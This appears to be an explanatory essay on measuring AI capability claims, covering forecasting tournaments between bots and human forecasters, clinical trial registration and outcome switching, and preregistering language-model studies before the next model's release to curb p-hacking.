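| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The expected score in the second row is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

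Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not a proper scoring rule, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by distinguishing a near-certainty from a toss-up.

Even proper scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. A forecaster who always states the true probability will average a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance.

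### Bots against professionals

In 2025 there was good evidence that models could not match the best human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best model on ForecastBench that October, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Metaculus's professionals were also well ahead of the bots.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compare a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters. In spring 2026, ten forecasters chosen by Metaculus, known as Pros, answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer, then combined each group's forecasts and compared the two teams on the shared questions. Luck in the selection would therefore give a bot no particular advantage in the comparison.

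On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave that outcome 60%, a bot team 20 points behind gave it about 49%, and a team 0.26 points behind gave it 59.8%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
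| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest lead was 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

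A statistical tie does not show that the teams are equally good. The summer p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the Pros or the bots could really be six points better. The spring result had a smaller margin, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If Metaculus had defined a match beforehand as a difference of under five points, the spring result would have qualified and the summer result would not, although the summer average was closer to zero. Reducing the spring margin to one point would have taken about 1,300 shared questions instead of 99.

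The questions separated stronger forecasters from weaker ones, since in summer a team made up of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the Pros. This is evidence against the explanation that the teams tied because the questions were too easy. When everyone can see that an event is nearly certain, good and mediocre forecasters get almost the same score.

The Pros still do better in the individual rankings, though luck affects these more. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

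The software around a model also affects its tournament results. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give a model some news articles and a standard prompt. One of these won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten. The winner that season, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

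### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete individually on about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, this was a statistical dead heat, given the luck involved. An AI won the Cup for the first time in September, when AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

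This result refutes the claim that an AI cannot win a tournament against strong human forecasters, but it's weak evidence that AIs are now better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, shortly before the end. If those ten forecasters were equally skilled and luck decided their final order, AIs would take the top two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9).

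### ForecastBench and copied forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) created ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half, which FRI calls market questions, come from forecasting and betting sites. Market questions often concern one-off events, so FRI considers them the better test of human-like judgment.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

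The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the current systems answered. FRI therefore has to adjust for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep revising. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. In the Metaculus comparison, the Pros answer new questions every season, which avoids the problem of old forecasts.

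Good Judgment also objects that models can copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows the forecaster the site's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price can be read as a probability, so a model can get a respectable score by repeating it. FRI had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates how much seeing the market price helps models. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, FRI's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments typically made the forecast worse.

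Dominus also compared 527 entrants with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is slightly more accurate than the price they saw. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests, which is needed because a few entrants will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system (score 76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) came closest. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and each then beats the market. Copying the market price therefore explains much of the typical model's score, but it probably doesn't explain why Cassi's system matched the superforecasters, who had seen the prices too.

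Metaculus hides the human forecasts, which prevents bots from copying them directly, but a bot can still look for betting odds on similar questions elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd. The organisers can then show everyone the crowd's forecast, because repeating it is no improvement.

### Betting to win

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best average score when they report the probabilities they believe, but a forecaster who wants to come first may have a better chance by reporting different ones.

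Suppose twenty questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who answers as if one party were certain to win scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad, yet a single gambler against nine honest forecasters will win the tournament half the time. If two gamblers back different parties, one of them is sure to win.

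Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. It's unclear whether language models do this, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But even without any strategy, the top bot in a tournament with hundreds of bots may have won because it was overconfident in a direction that happened to be right.

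Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to win in all of them. This is a reason to trust a bot team that stays close to the Pros for two seasons more than the winner of one Cup. Adding questions that depend on the same election would not help rule out a lucky gamble.

### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasters can also test a limitation claim by predicting when AI will be able to do something. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores for June 2022 on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. The results are on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

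| Benchmark | Best score at its introduction | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued.

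The contest showed that informed people had been far too confident in their forecasts for one year, though it did not show who was right about what models would eventually be able to do. Steinhardt could also learn from it, and in mid-2022 he published new forecasts for July 2023, with a probability distribution for each benchmark. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

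Other forecasts from 2022 were also too low. In mid-2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. They expected models to take years to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but Planned Obsolescence notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this within months. In a forecasting tournament late that year, superforecasters again underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, while AI researchers did reasonably well by Steinhardt's account. Both groups also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted that a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

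These misses aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of models can raise many benchmark scores and reach several milestones at once. The results also depend on what people were asked to forecast. After Grace's first survey, in 2016, AI progressed faster in language and programming than the experts had expected, but more slowly in games and robotics.

### Predictions that sceptics won and lost

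The sceptics were right in one well-known case, radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a site that tracks dated predictions about AI, links to an August 2026 report that AI has changed the radiologist's job but not replaced it.

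De Neufville, a forecaster, argued in August 2025 that top humans still outperformed every language model on social and political questions. That year's Metaculus and ForecastBench results support this. He also suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. In August 2026 De Neufville, who works with Preseen, withdrew that doubt and wrote that they were now close to human performance. His 2025 claim was about the models of the time, so the later results don't make it wrong.

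According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver said in 2025 that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's prediction appears to be the more accurate one so far, but whether AI has already matched top forecasters depends on the meaning of "match".

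| Possible meaning of "match top human forecasters" | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench | Yes, in July 2026 |
| An AI wins the Metaculus Cup | Yes, in September 2026 |
| The best bot outranks every Pro on the shared Metaculus questions | No, four Pros ranked higher in summer 2026 |
| A team of bots beats the Pros by a statistically significant margin | No |

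All four readings are sensible. If Silver now chose the last one, Cowen's supporters could accuse him of changing his standard after the fact. If Cowen chose the first, Silver's supporters could say that a tie with forecasts from 2024 was never the point. The original statements don't show whether either of them would be changing his mind.

Vague wording also makes probabilities hard to interpret. One contest question asked whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave estimates between 5% and 80%, depending on the judging criteria. Two people who agree about American politics could therefore answer 5% and 80%, and their scores would make one look like a much better forecaster.

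Enthusiasts can move the goalposts as well. Hinton's prediction combined a claim about reading scans with advice about a profession. Somebody defending it today can point to how well AI reads certain scans, while a critic can point to the number of radiologists still working. (Medicine has the same problem when researchers change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data.)

### Passing the test without the ability

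When a model passes a benchmark that sceptics expected it to fail, they often reply that the benchmark did not measure the ability. They are sometimes right, though the reply can look like moving the goalposts. MMLU was designed to close the gap between test scores and "true language understanding", because models had beaten people on earlier language tests without understanding language as well as people do. GPT-4 later scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the 89.8% that would count as expert level in each subject. That does not make it an expert in all those subjects, since answering multiple-choice questions is only a small part of what experts do.

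Earlier cases give the sceptics some support. ERNIE got a perfect score on HumanEval, but it could reproduce almost all of the problems from memory. GPT-5.4 did far worse at recognising false mathematical statements than at olympiad proofs. Epoch AI had agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers and saw no evidence that newer models were better at learning on the fly.

But a sceptic can give this reply after every success, and then no result could count against the claim. The reply is more convincing if the sceptic has said beforehand what else a model with the real ability should be able to do. In 2021, for example, a sceptic could have written: "If a model scores 50% on MATH, I expect it to score below 20% on new competition problems of the same difficulty, because it will have learned the patterns in the old ones." Later contests could have disproved that prediction, but not the vaguer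 claim that "MATH isn't real mathematics".

A bet between a sceptic and an enthusiast should therefore specify:

- the test and the pass mark, with a second test of the same ability on new problems;
- the deadline, and which models count;
- the tools, computing budget and number of attempts;
- who decides, and what happens if the test is withdrawn or turns out to be faulty;
- what the loser will concede.

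People usually don't specify what the sceptic will concede if the model passes. If the sceptic will concede only that "a model passed this test", the bet is only about the test. If the sceptic agrees to give up the claim that models cannot do multi-step mathematics, both sides have to decide beforehand whether passing the test would be good enough evidence against that claim.

### Predicting a score from a description

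A prediction about a benchmark is more informative if we know how predictable the score was. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model can forecast a score from a written description of the task, without seeing any of the questions. They released their dataset as Precog in September 2025 and have since revised it and renamed it EvalCast.

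The current version contains 2,290 scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o achieved in published experiments, each with a description of the task, the data collection, and the prompting method. A language model wrote the descriptions from the papers, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. The forecasting model predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Forecaster | Average error, papers from 2023–2024 | Average error, papers from 2025 |
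|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average score | 21.4 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 points | 19.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 points | 14.8 points |

GPT-5's error was almost the same on the 2025 papers, which came out after its training cutoff, as on the other group, which suggests that it was not just recalling published results. In a small pilot study, seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average. GPT-5 did better on the same tasks. It was also well above chance at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would have the higher score, especially when the scores were far apart.

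This gives researchers an easy way to check claims that a result is surprising. Before running a new test that is supposed to expose a weakness, a researcher could record the score that GPT-5 predicts from the description, along with predictions from a few colleagues. If the tested model then scores 30% and all the predictions were about 30%, the test may still be useful, but the researcher can't present the result as surprising. The record also prevents a critic who predicted 60% from saying afterwards that the failure was obvious.

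An average error of nearly 15 points is too large for setting a pass mark, because a predicted score of 40% could easily turn out to be 25% or 55%. Park and colleagues predicted how existing models would do on other tasks, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters had to predict how future models would do on a known task. A bet about AI progress requires a forecast about future models, and the Precog results don't show that GPT-5 would have been closer than the superforecasters' forecast of 13%.

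## Clinical trial registries

For about twenty years, medical researchers have had to enter a clinical trial's design in a public registry before the first patient joins, and name the outcome that will decide whether the treatment worked. Medical journals and the US Congress introduced these rules because many failed trials were never published, and because researchers could choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. Several teams have since studied how much registration changed and why it often fails.

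### Unpublished trials and switched outcomes

Selective reporting is hard to measure because an unpublished trial usually leaves no public trace. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, addressed this problem by using files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants approval for a drug has to register its trials with the FDA, specify the methods in advance, and later submit the results, good or bad. Turner and colleagues searched for journal articles matching 74 registered studies of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. If they found no article for a study, they wrote to the company.

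| FDA's verdict on the study | Studies | Published, in line with the verdict | Published as positive, against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 studies, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the studies, published and unpublished, to be positive. The drugs beat placebo overall, but the average benefit in the journals was 32% larger than in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had never submitted the unpublished studies or the journals had rejected them.

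"Not published" here means that a study had no article of its own. In *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of 74 antidepressant trials, 32 had no separate article, but only nine of those were completely unpublished. The other 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, which rarely gave these trials' individual results on the original question.

The 11 negative or questionable studies published as positive had all missed their primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to decide whether the drug worked. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a better one. This practice, called outcome switching, can make a useless drug look effective because trials measure many outcomes. Under the usual statistical test, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one outcome. If a trial measures 14 unrelated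 outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 30% (1 − 0.975¹⁴). Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but researchers who choose the outcome afterwards still have far more than one chance to succeed.

### The journals' rule and the US law

Congress ordered a public registry in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but registration remained largely voluntary. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, would require registration. They would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the time enrolment started. Researchers who wanted to publish in those journals could no longer wait for the results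 before deciding whether to disclose a trial.

A 2007 US law required more kinds of trials to be registered and many of them to post summary results, including harmful side effects. The public database for these results opened in September 2008, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*. Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials* (2019) lists the penalties, which include fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal research grants. A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified and extended these requirements.

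The editors' second statement, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, adopted a list of 20 items that every entry must contain. Many are administrative, such as the sponsor, the source of funding and a contact person. The items that restrict what researchers can report later are:

- the registration date and the expected start date;
- the treatment, its duration and what the researchers will compare it with;
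- the rules for which patients can take part;
- the target number of patients;
- the primary outcome, including when it will be measured (for example, blood pressure at 12 months);
- the key secondary outcomes.

The time of measurement matters because a drug may appear to work after three months but not after twelve. Researchers who registered only "blood pressure" as the outcome could report whichever month looked better.

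### Fewer positive heart trials after 2000

Advocates of registration often cite Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

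Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers in those trials had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

The share of trials using a placebo barely changed, so the fall in the success rate can't be explained by later treatments being tested against stronger alternatives. Unpublished failures can't explain it either, since they would have raised the later success rate. Two other changes could also have contributed. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI became more closely involved in running its trials. A low success rate is also normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*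 found that only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

The later trials also measured different outcomes. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. The rest mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to prevent. But successes fell even among trials that counted deaths and other serious events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes doesn't explain the fall.

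A bigger problem for the causal reading is that 18 of the 25 "registered" trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov launched in 2000. Their researchers registered there after starting the trials but before publishing. Registration might still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end if they registered before seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

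A fall in positive results can come from more honest reporting or from less effective treatments. The FDA's files separate the two, because they contain a verdict on every trial whether or not anybody published it. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA judged half of these positive, about the same share as before. But researchers now published 47% of the trials that were not positive in a way that agreed with the FDA, up from 11%. (The 2008 figures give 3 of 36, or 8%; the update counts 4 of 37.)

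The update's list of trials also allows a rough comparison by registration. All 22 trials with a public registry number were published, though two appeared only in a favourable combined article. Six of the eight trials without a number went unpublished, but five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so they may reflect one company's decisions. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could also have made companies more open. Still, the antidepressant trials are better evidence for registration than the heart trials, because the share of successful trials stayed the same while reporting improved.

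### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried a stricter form of registration called a registered report, in which researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can demand changes, and if the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result. This also prevents the journal from favoring positive findings, which an ordinary registry does not do.

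In "An Excess of Positive Results" (2021), Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared registered reports with 152 randomly chosen psychology papers that contained a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Part of this gap may arise because researchers use registered reports to test riskier hypotheses or to repeat studies they already doubt. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 talk on preliminary data, Scheel reported that 42 of 68 registered reports included a replication, while none of the ordinary papers did. But the registered reports without replications still supported their first hypothesis just 54% of the time, so replications can't account for most of the gap. Riskier original hypotheses might account for some of it.

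The 96% figure is suspicious even without a comparison. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, about 80% of studies would find support, and psychology studies are known for having low power. The 96% figure is somewhat generous because it includes partial support. Some results must therefore have been left out or changed before publication.

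O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers on similar subjects and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Studies were not randomly assigned to a format, so it remains unclear whether the format caused the difference. Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's review or promise to publish, is less clearly associated with fewer positive results. In 193 matched pairs of psychology studies, the average share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without it.

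### Vague, late and unchecked entries

A registry entry restricts researchers only if it is specific, filed early, and compared with the finished paper. All three conditions often fail. When De Angelis and colleagues reviewed the registry in 2005, some companies had entered "investigational drug" where the form asked for the drug's name. Such an entry has a valid date and number, but nobody searching for trials of a particular drug would find it.

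Late registration also defeats the purpose, because researchers who register after seeing the data can enter whichever outcome gave a favorable result. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues note that many journals that officially support the ICMJE rule still publish trials registered late or not at all. Legal penalties have not helped much either, because by 2022 the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

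Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals compare trial papers with the trials' original plans. They checked all 67 trials published in five journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change. For each trial, the team found the outcomes set before it began, using the registry if no pre-trial protocol was public, and looked for them in the paper.

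The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes (5.4 per trial) without declaring them as new. At least one undeclared discrepancy appeared in 58 trials (87%). That figure overstates how often the main finding was in doubt, because a single missing secondary outcome counted as a discrepancy. In NEJM, for example, 27 of 28 primary outcomes were correctly reported, yet 20 of 22 trials had a discrepancy.

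Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all the letters they received online. NEJM and JAMA rejected all of the letters sent to them.

The editors' replies help explain why switching persists. The editors of *Annals* argued that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair point about rigid plans, but CONSORT already allows declared changes, and the researchers had declared only 14% of the new outcomes. *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in a registry entry a matter for the people who run the registry. *NEJM*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took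 the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

Even careful checkers can confuse similar outcomes. In a trial of a 12-week treatment for hepatitis C, the researchers had promised to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks *after* treatment ended. NEJM's editors insisted that the paper contained this result, but they were looking at the figures for the fourth week *of* treatment.

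Registered studies in other fields also depart from their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a team led by Clayson followed 385 preregistered studies and registered reports. Of the 92 that had led to a published paper, only 15 fully kept to their registration.

### The same faults in tests of models

Each of these faults has a counterpart in model testing, and a registry entry could expose most of them.

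| Fault in a clinical trial | Counterpart in a model test | What the entry would have to state |
|---|---|---|
| A failed trial stays unpublished | A company tests five models and reports one | Every model to be tested, and a date for reporting all results |
| Researchers highlight the best of many outcomes | A tester tries many prompts and reports one | The exact prompt, or the rule for choosing it |
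| The primary outcome changes after the data arrive | The pass mark rises after the model passes | The pass mark, and which result would refute the claim |
| Researchers choose a convenient time to measure | A tester stops when the score looks right | The number of attempts and the computing budget |
| The entry says "investigational drug" | The entry says "a leading chatbot" | The exact model version and settings |

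*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example of selective reporting, in which a team runs three studies of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. It also warns about studies that leave out the model version, prompts and settings.

Leaving some prompts out of a report can change the reported score even when the prompts make no real difference. Suppose a model answers half of all questions of some kind correctly, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, each on 100 fresh questions. Each score has a standard error of five points, so on average the lowest of the 20 will be about 41% and the highest about 59%. A critic could publish the lowest and a company the highest. If they had each registered a single prompt in advance, or the average of all 20, both would report something close to 50%.

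### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

A dated registry entry is weaker evidence in model testing than in medicine, because a tester can easily run the test first and then register the result as a prediction. Putting 100 questions to a model can be done in a few minutes without anyone else knowing, whereas a large trial takes years and involves patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, so many people know when it began. This does not apply if someone else controls the questions or the model until after registration, as First Proof's organisers did in their later batches by running the systems themselves.

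If a company hides a bad result for a public model, an outsider can often repeat the test for a few dollars, which is much easier than repeating a clinical trial with thousands of patients. Unreported tests do the most damage when outsiders can't run the model because the company never released it or has since withdrawn it.

Models also change much faster than drugs. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so doctors can still use a trial from 1990. US law generally gives a trial's sponsor a year after the main data collection ends to post the results, but models went from almost no points on the USAMO to nearly full marks within a year. A registry of model tests would need reporting deadlines of weeks, and every entry would have to list the model versions its conclusion covers.

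Publishing a full plan is also riskier for a language model test than for a drug trial, because a developer can train the next model on any questions in a public entry, while publication doesn't change how a drug works. The tester can instead publish the rules and deposit the questions in encrypted form, as First Proof did with its answers in February.

Enforcement is the hardest part to copy. The 2005 rule worked because researchers needed the journals, and the journals could refuse unregistered trials. AI companies announce results on their own websites, so they lose little if a journal turns them down. Scientific conferences could set a similar rule for academic critics, and governments or large customers could ask companies for registered tests before relying on a claim about a model. Any such rule should exempt exploratory work, since researchers try prompts constantly. The ICMJE similarly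 exempted early trials that mainly look for serious toxicity and required registration for trials meant to change medical practice. For models, the rule would cover tests meant to support a public claim about what a model can or cannot do.

### Registries for AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public registry of planned AI evaluations comparable to ClinicalTrials.gov, though several projects provide parts of one. Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for language models, has had a register since 8 May 2026 (Inspect Evals, *About the Register*, 2026). The register lists the software for running each test, so a researcher can find a test but can't see who plans to run it or who ran it without publishing the results.

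*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura, 2026) presents a shared database of evaluation results, which covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by June. It makes published scores easier to compare, but it contains only results that somebody chose to make public. Journal readers in 2004 had the same problem, since even if they had collected every published antidepressant trial, 94% would have been positive.

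Other projects address what a registration should contain. PREP-Eval is a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. Developers following it should state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they preregistered this, so that they don't change the criterion after seeing the results. Both could supply the fields for a registry entry, but neither requires anyone to file one.

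Researchers who want to register a model test can already use the Open Science Framework, a general website for research plans and data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its protocol there and lists its departures from the plan. According to its methods section, the registration came before the paper appeared online. As with the heart trials, this gives weaker assurance than registering before anyone had seen the data. A tester who registers before the developer releases the model can give the stronger assurance, because the release date is public.

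## Registering a study before the next model is released

Having researchers register a study before the model they will test is available stops them from running the test first and registering it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this for studies that use language models as research tools, for example to label thousands of texts before a statistical analysis.

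Studies of language models are easy to manipulate. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, warn that a researcher's choice of model and prompt can bias the labels the model assigns and everything calculated from them. A researcher who wants a particular result can keep changing the prompt, the settings or the output format until it appears, which is a form of p-hacking. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis rules. Depending on the combination, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

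*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommended registering such work at a time when researchers in language processing rarely discussed it. Vaccaro's registration form also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but if the models are already available, readers have to trust the answer.

### How the protocol works

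The researcher first uses current models to settle the whole procedure. She then registers it, along with a list of the kinds of future models that are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. She can tune her prompts during the first step, but only on models that won't decide the result.

Waiting for a newer model without registering the study first would not give the same protection, because a researcher could search for a convenient prompt on that model too. Four of the six models tested after the study was registered still gave a false result with at least one of the prompts and settings tried.

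### Two tasks with known answers

To measure how well this works, the researchers chose two tasks with known correct results. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or human-written. The researchers treated all the reviews as human-written, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero, and they counted a result of 3% or more as a successful hack. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one person, and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in 50% of the pairs, and a hack meant choosing it at least 53% of the time.

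Each task ran in 11 configurations. One prompt asked the model to consider evidence for the false result, and another described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases. Other configurations changed the randomness of the output or presented ten items at once. Even a harmless-looking change could affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time with the plain prompt, but 13% when it read them in batches of ten.

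For each hack, the researchers checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model released, skipping any model that gave no valid output. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that failed on that next model. The 13% result counts as mitigated because the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled no reviews as AI-written in the same batches.

| Task | Valid results | Hacks | Hacks blocked | Mitigation rate (95% confidence interval) |
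|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 197 | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 184 | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |

These figures cover 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen came out before the researchers registered their experiment on 25 March 2026, and six came out afterwards. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the newest model released before that date. Six of them failed on Grok 4.20, which the researchers treated as the first eligible model.

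### How much of the effect is luck?

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. About 24% of all valid diary results were hacks, and 27% of the hacks carried over, so a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so many of these hacks may have been lucky results that would have disappeared with a fresh set of diaries, even on the same model.

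The researchers set the bar at 53% to pick up small shifts. A conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the next model, the same two configurations gave 51% and 53%, so neither would have passed the conventional test.

The peer reviews are a better test because a correct model would never cross the 3% threshold by chance. About 12% of all valid results were hacks. Of these, 26% carried over, so some configurations exploited a weakness that several models shared. Registration for the next model still blocked about three quarters of the hacks.

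### Attempts to defeat the protocol

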